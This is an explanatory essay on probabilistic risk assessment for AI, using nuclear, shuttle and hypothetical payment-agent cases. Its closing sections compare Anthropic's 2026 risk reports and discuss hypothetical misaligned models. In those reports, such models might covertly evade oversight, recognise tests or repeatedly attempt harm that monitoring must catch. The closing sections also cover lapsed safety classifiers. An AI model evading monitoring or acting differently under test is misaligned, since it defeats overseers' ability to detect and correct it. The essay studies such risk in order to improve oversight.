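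Safety margins are simpler, but they usually multiply the calculated chance of a loss, while the chance of a loss from an unsound analysis has to be added. Suppose a regulator allows a yearly chance of loss of one in 10,000, and a company aims for one in 100,000. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the company's analysis is unsound, and a 5 per cent yearly chance of the loss in that case, this adds one in 2,000. That is five times the limit however low the calculated figure is, so a larger margin wouldn't help. The company would need better evidence that the analysis is sound, or safeguards that would still work if it weren't.

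Another option is to present the result as a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues report that many current AI risk models may already produce lower bounds, because they cover only a fraction of all scenarios. They consider such figures useful for finding the largest known pathways and comparing safeguards, but much less suitable for showing that a system is safe enough. Missing pathways can only raise the total, but the estimates for the pathways in the model may be too high, so even "at least 1.4 per cent" may be too strong. It would be more accurate to say "1.4 per cent from the three pathways we studied, with nothing included for others".

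### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) is the best-known case of these problems. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people and some consultants for three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. They used event trees to trace thousands of possible accidents and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at one in 20,000 per year, or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors. They gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction and thought it unlikely that they had missed an accident that would significantly change the total.

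The commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain the uncertainty was greater than a factor of five. The study team had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods and dealt poorly with failures that share a cause. It had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. Other choices made the risk look too high, such as giving no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident.

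The reviewers disagreed about how much omitted accident sequences could raise the estimate. Nobody had yet found one that would double or triple it, and some reviewers concluded that unknown sequences would raise it by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method on such a complex system to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

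Defenders of the study also found its range too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

In January 1979, the commission accepted the Lewis group's findings. In a statement to Congress, it withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It still wanted its staff to use the method more widely. They could use the study's estimates to compare designs, for example, but not as the main basis for a decision.

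Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to the President's Commission that investigated, a relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, but an indicator light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators' mistakes turned a minor incident into a serious accident. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the regulator's priorities didn't reflect this finding.

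The accident is weaker evidence about the rate of core melts. By late 1978, American companies had run their largest reactors for about 300 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time is 1.5 per cent. At the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, it is 7 per cent, and at one in 1,000 it is 26 per cent. The accident therefore favours the higher rates, but one accident isn't enough to establish which rate is right, particularly as only part of the core melted.

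The study's structure was thus more useful than its total risk estimate. The accident didn't involve an exotic pathway that the team had overlooked, and a regulator who had followed the study's ranking of dangers would have looked harder at the right problems. The method also regained support after the accident, when investigators called for more risk assessment. Earlier, the decision to limit its use "had a chilling effect on the staff", as a former official recalled in a history on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *reactor safety study* page.

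### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any given flight. Working engineers said about one in 100, while managers said about one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

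The shuttles flew 135 times, and two, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, were lost. If the engineers' figure had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39 per cent. With the managers' figure, it would have been about one in a million. NASA analysts later used what they had learned over the whole programme to estimate the risk at roughly one in ten for the earliest flights and one in 90 for the last. So even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic about the early years.

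The 24 safe flights before *Challenger* may have reassured the managers. But by the method for clean records, 24 flights without a loss give an upper bound of 11.7 per cent on the chance of losing a flight, so that record couldn't rule out a chance of one in ten. An outsider who knew nothing about rockets could have made a better estimate than the managers by giving their reasoning a 90 per cent chance of being sound and using the engineers' figure otherwise. The result would have been about one in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure.

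People at NASA already knew about the problems that caused the two shuttle accidents, so omitted pathways don't explain the error. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and foam had often broken off the fuel tank and hit the orbiter. But people at NASA came to treat damage that a shuttle had survived as a sign that it could survive more. Even with a complete list of pathways, assessors can underestimate the risk if they treat near misses as successes.

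### Comparing several models

A second model with a different structure can reveal mistakes that checking the first would miss. Suppose another team ignores the payment agent's four steps and estimates how much money could leave each hour and how long the clients would take to notice. It puts the chance of the top event at 4 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent in the first model. The teams trace the difference to their assumptions about the clients, who would notice within a day according to one team and within three according to the other, so the company now knows to measure how long clients take to notice.

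The two models may also support the same decision even when their totals differ. If both show that a daily limit would prevent more harm than extra training for clerks, the company can choose the limit without settling which total is right. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement can matter more than accurate absolute figures. They also expect different questions to need different models. A model that shows clearly whether a risk has crossed a threshold may not show which safeguard would reduce it most.

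If the teams can't resolve their disagreement, they can average the two results, which gives 2.7 per cent with equal weights. Jackson and colleagues point to Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted better. It has produced well-calibrated weather forecasts, but forecasters learn every day whether it rained, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

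Smaller losses can supply part of that record. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a model also predicts the right number of smaller disasters. Suppose the four-step model predicts about one loss of more than $1 million in 20 deployment-years, but six have occurred in that time. The chance of six or more would be about 0.06 per cent if the model were right, so the assessor should no longer be 90 per cent confident in it. A correct prediction would be less informative, because small losses may have different causes from large ones.

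Agreement between models is more reassuring the more independent the models are. Suppose two models both give 0.7 per cent for the pathway through large transfers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound. If their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is 1 per cent, and allowing for error raises the estimate to only 0.74 per cent. If the second model has a 50 per cent chance of being unsound whenever the first is, the chance that both are unsound rises to 5 per cent, and the estimate rises to 0.9 per cent.

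Making safety arguments independent of each other takes deliberate effort. A 2008 safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, first argued that any black holes it made would evaporate at once. The analysis then assumed that they wouldn't, and argued that cosmic rays would have been making similar black holes for billions of years, and that these would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An error in the theory of evaporation would not affect this second argument.

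Two models of the payment agent are unlikely to be so separate. Both teams may have read the same incident reports, asked the same language model for ideas, or believed the company's claim that the agent couldn't change its own approval limit. If that claim is false, their agreement is very little evidence that the models are right. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team try to estimate the risk objectively, another try to show that the danger is real, and each criticise the other's work. For the payment agent, the second team could start by trying to change the limit.

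## Recording the reasoning and finding which uncertainties matter

If an assessor says only that the payment agent's fourth step has a 10 per cent probability, a critic can call the figure too low but can't say where the mistake is. If the assessor adds "because clients will notice within a day", a fraud investigator can reply that many clients don't check their accounts at weekends.

Wisakanto and colleagues call this kind of record-keeping *uncertainty tracing*. In PRA for AI, assessors keep a log in which they must record, for each pathway:

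- the feature of the AI system that starts it, and the main steps;
- the key assumptions, with reasons for them;
- the quality of the evidence and how relevant it is;
- known doubts and possible biases;
- the likelihood and severity estimates;
- how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong.

Assessors also note which broad kind of harm to society the pathway belongs to, and explain any interactions they have included. They record test results as evidence, along with the test conditions. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, assessors record how the testers did it and how closely the test resembles the step in the pathway, rather than simply copying 30 per cent into the estimate.

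An entry for the payment agent's fourth step might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Losses pass $100 million before people intervene, given that the agent can make large transfers alone, has issued a run of bad ones, and the automatic checks have missed them |
| Estimate | Median 10%, 90 per cent range 2% to 50% |
| Assumptions | Bad transfers take about $2 million an hour across all clients. Someone notices within a day and can stop the agent within an hour. Clients recover none of the money. |
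| Evidence | A bank's records of how quickly clients reported 40 past frauds (good quality, but human clerks made the payments); estimates from five specialists |
| Doubts and biases | The records leave out frauds that nobody reported. All five specialists work for large banks, whose clients may be more careful than ours. |
| Sensitivity | If clients took three days to notice, the estimate would be about 50%, and the pathway's median would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% |
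| Reopen | On 30 June 2027, or sooner if the company releases a new version of the agent, or any run of bad transfers goes unnoticed for more than a day |
| Owner | The company's head of payment risk |

At $2 million an hour, losses reach $48 million after one day and $144 million after three, so the estimate depends heavily on how soon someone notices. A reader can see this from the entry and ask for better evidence about how long that would take.

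The last two rows follow Wisakanto and colleagues' advice that organisations define what triggers a new assessment and name someone responsible for starting it. Their triggers include major model updates, newly discovered ways to exploit the system, and scheduled reviews. They also have assessors save a dated copy of the finished log, which makes it harder to quietly revise an assumption after something has gone wrong.

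### Guidance from nuclear and food safety

NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty, first published in 2009, separates uncertainty about the numbers, about the model, and about whether the analysis is complete. Analysts then look for the "key" uncertainties, those that could change the decision, and recalculate the result under other reasonable assumptions. If the analysis leaves out a type of accident, they can show that it matters little, calculate an upper limit on its risk, or restrict the decision to what the analysis covers. Our company could restrict its decision by releasing the agent only for payments below $10,000 until someone has studied larger ones.

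The European Food Safety Authority's 2018 guidance tells assessors to combine the effects of as many uncertainties as they can into one statement of how uncertain the conclusion is, using expert judgement where they can't calculate. They must list any uncertainties they could not include, because the conclusion depends on assumptions about them. The guidance also defines terms as probability ranges, so "likely" means 66 to 90 per cent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 10 per cent.

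Assessors record much the same material in the PRA for AI log, but writing down a doubt doesn't change the estimate. An assessor could list six serious doubts and still leave a scenario in its original likelihood band. Under the European guidance, the assessor would have to state the combined effect of those doubts, while the American guidance would help the assessor decide which ones to pursue.

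### Which step contributes most

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. The simplest version moves one step across its range and keeps the others at their medians. If the errors in the payment agent's four estimates are independent, the assessor can also calculate how much each contributes to the overall uncertainty. The variances add up on a logarithmic scale, so the fourth step's share is

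$$\frac{(\ln 5)^2}{(\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 3)^2 + (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 5)^2} \approx 58\%$$

| Step | Pathway's probability across the step's 90 per cent range | Share of variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permission for large transfers | 0.2% to 0.45% | 4% |
| Wrong or manipulated transfers | 0.1% to 0.9% | 27% |
| Automatic checks miss them | 0.15% to 0.6% | 11% |
| Losses pass $100 million | 0.06% to 1.5% | 58% |

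If better evidence cut the fourth step's error factor from 5 to 1.5, the error factor for the whole pathway would fall from 8.2 to 4.1. Knowing the first step exactly would reduce it only to 7.9. The company could easily audit its clients' approval settings, but it would learn very little about the total risk.

Murray and colleagues suggest looking for the input whose uncertainty most raises the upper limit of the risk, and for the disagreement between experts that most affects the result. They expect amounts, such as the number of attacks, to need attention before probabilities, because an amount has no maximum.

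### When a doubt is worth studying

A step can be very uncertain without being worth studying. The *value of information* is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the company learned something before making it. If no possible answer would change the decision, the value is zero.

The 24-hour hold costs $2 million a year. If it would block this whole pathway, as assumed earlier, it is worth buying when the mean probability of a $100 million loss is above 2 per cent. With independent errors the mean is 0.7 per cent, so the company should not buy the hold. Even if the company learned that the agent was certain to obtain permission for large transfers, the mean would rise only to about 1.3 per cent. Learning the exact probability of that first step would therefore not change the decision, so the information has no value here.

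Learning the true probability of the fourth step would change the decision only if it were above about 48 per cent, which has a 5 to 6 per cent chance under the assessor's distribution. Averaged over all the possible answers, knowing this probability exactly would be worth about $50,000 a year, compared with about $9,000 for the second step and almost nothing for the third. These are upper limits on the value of a real study, which would leave some doubt.

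The calculation changes if one unknown, such as how closely clients supervise the agent, drives all four steps. The mean is then 3 per cent, so the company should buy the hold unless it learns more. But the true probability is below 2 per cent in almost four-fifths of the draws, and a company that knew it was in one of these cases could save most of the hold's cost. Learning the true probability would be worth up to about $1.3 million a year, roughly 25 times as much as knowing the fourth step when the errors are independent. The assessor should therefore check whether the steps share an unknown before paying to refine any one of them.

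### Testing an assessment before the outcome is known

Waiting for a $100 million loss is an undesirable way to test the 0.7 per cent estimate, and a single loss would not show whether it was right. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that rare events make validation very hard, and that assessors may not be able to reproduce each other's absolute risk levels exactly. Some indirect tests are still possible.

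One way to test recorded reasoning is to see whether an outsider can find mistakes in it. Murray and colleagues had a cybersecurity expert review twelve estimates, three of them falsified, and the expert objected to all three. Murray and colleagues took this as a sign that their process works, at least for cybercrime. If the expert objected to nothing else, luck is an unlikely explanation, because someone choosing three of the twelve at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of picking those three. But a reviewer who objected to nine of the twelve at random would include all three false ones 38 per cent of the time, so the strength of the result also depends on how many genuine estimates the expert objected to.

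Three successes are also weak evidence of how often a reviewer would catch mistakes in general. A reviewer who catches only 37 per cent of errors would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty, so the result is compatible with a reviewer who misses most errors. It is even weaker evidence about other reviewers. A stronger test would use several experts and include some subtle errors, such as two steps that count the same safeguard twice.

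The assessor can also back-test parts of the model. Suppose the experts gave 90 per cent ranges for 20 quantities that the company later measured, such as how long clients take to report a fraud. About 18 of the ranges should contain the measured value. If only 11 do, the experts are overconfident, and the assessor should widen their other ranges. Murray and colleagues propose a similar check on the total. If a model predicts that AI will increase yearly damage tenfold and consistent damage figures show no change, someone should review the model. This is a good test of a large predicted increase, but it would not detect an error in the estimate for a once-in-a-century disaster.

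A third test is whether the conclusions, such as the ranking of safeguards, stay the same under reasonable changes to the inputs. If the ranking stays the same, it doesn't depend on the disputed numbers, though it could still be wrong because of a mistake shared by every version of the analysis.

### Comparing the result with a limit

Suppose a regulator allows a probability of up to 1 per cent a year for the pathway through large transfers. The mean of 0.7 per cent is below the limit, but the upper end of the 90 per cent range, 2.5 per cent, is above it. About 17 per cent of the draws are also above it. Whether the agent passes depends on which figure the regulator uses, so the regulator should specify this before anyone does the calculation.

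American nuclear regulators generally compare the mean with their numerical guidelines and look more closely at key uncertainties when the result is near the limit. The mean suits a regulator who oversees many companies and wants to control total expected harm. Using the upper end of the range makes more sense if exceeding the limit even once would be unacceptable, and it gives companies a reason to collect better evidence. But it rewards assessors for reporting ranges that are too narrow, so it works only if someone checks the ranges.

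A limit on total risk also has to be divided among the pathways. Murray and colleagues propose estimating what share of the total risk a modelled scenario represents, using that share to set a limit for the scenario, calculating how much safeguards must reduce the scenario's risk to meet it, and then measuring whether they do. The pathway through large transfers accounts for half of the payment agent's total of 1.4 per cent, or 0.7 per cent. If the limit on the total were 1 per cent, this pathway's limit would be 0.5 per cent, and safeguards would have to reduce its probability by almost 30 per cent. The company could then test whether a safeguard such as the hold achieves that reduction.

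An assessor can rank safeguards on the same pathway without an accurate estimate of its total probability. That total is the product of the probabilities of the steps, so halving any one of them halves the result. If a daily limit would cut the fourth step's probability by 80 per cent and better fraud software would cut the third's by half, the daily limit reduces the pathway's probability more, even if the assessor's total is ten times too high. The ranking depends only on the estimates of 80 and 50 per cent, which the company can partly test. It becomes less reliable when the safeguards act on different pathways, because the assessor then has to know which pathway is more probable. A ranking also can't show whether the best safeguard is worth its price.

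### Three risk reports from one developer

Anthropic published several reports on the risks of its own models in 2026, and three of them can be compared using the items in the PRA for AI log. The report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". The wider Risk Report of February rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research as very low. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, as low.

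All three therefore give their main estimates in words. This is a problem when the argument has several steps. One claim in the August report is that certain kinds of catastrophic harm are "likely to be mitigated". In outline, the argument is that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, monitoring would probably cover many of the attempts, the monitoring would probably detect at least one, and staff would then probably prevent the harm. If each "probably" means 66 to 90 per cent, as "likely" does in the European food guidance, the probability that all four hold is between 19 and 66 per cent, which is at best barely "likely". Anthropic may have higher probabilities in mind, but a reader needs the numbers to check whether the conclusion follows.

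The August report is much clearer about its assumptions. It makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to secretly get around the company's oversight. Several later claims depend on this one because they treat the lack of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. If the first claim is wrong, all of these later claims become weaker at once, just as a single unknown can affect all four of the payment agent's steps.

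The report also lists its limitations, the first of which is that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Others are that abilities may change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. The log requires entries like these under "known doubts". But because the report gives its estimates in words, readers can't calculate how much the overall rating would change if one of these doubts proved correct.

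A separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", covers missing pathways. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the core threats leave out cyberattacks. Anthropic's reason is that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. That is a choice of top event, and readers can dispute it because the report states it.

According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" between February and August, and Anthropic became less confident in its rating for automated research, partly because models had reached the top of the best tests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, attributes a higher August rating to greater uncertainty rather than new evidence of danger. That is a sensible reason to raise an estimate, since a wider range usually raises the mean.

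Anthropic also revised a February rating on chemical and biological weapons after discovering that classifiers meant to block help with such weapons had been off for 11 months in one part of its work, covering 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anyone who relied on the February rating was relying on a safeguard that was partly switched off. Writing down the assumption that "the classifiers cover all traffic" would not have prevented this, but assigning someone in the log to check it every month might have shortened the gap. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using *key control indicators*, which measure whether a safeguard is working, for this purpose.

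### Scrutiny and secrecy

Detailed documentation can make useful criticism possible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the February section on automated research and found that it had significant problems with analytical rigour and did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR would have had much less to criticise if the section had given only a rating of "very low".

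But documentation can look more rigorous than it is. The August report runs to 186 pages, and few readers will check them all. An assessor can choose a rating first and fill in the reasons afterwards, and the log may look the same as an honest one. Length and numbered claims are therefore weak evidence of quality. It is better evidence if outsiders have found mistakes and the assessor has changed an estimate as a result.

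A public version of a report can also mislead readers by what it leaves out. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace of the company's research. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the public August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called exceeding 2 "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions may express the same best guess, but only the private one shows that the threshold is well within the range of uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning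 threshold.

METR could reach that view because Anthropic gave it private data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company gives outside evaluators deep access because it can't publish information that would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. The terms of access have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers.

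METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it differently, so they have to trust METR's judgement where they might otherwise have checked its reasoning.

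Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. Reviewers can also judge whether the secrecy is justified. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) asked METR and an internal team to comment on whether its redactions were appropriate. Secrecy is less of a problem for models built mostly on public information, and in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI promises to release the experts' reasons and the prompts and code behind the language model's estimates.

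A company that has to keep its evidence secret could still publish how much the evidence changed each estimate. The payment agent's developer might refuse to describe the bank's fraud checks, since thieves would read the description too. It could still say that it puts the third step at 30 per cent with the secret test results and would put it at 60 per cent without them. Readers would then know that results they can't see halved the pathway's estimated probability, and an outside evaluator would know which results to check first.
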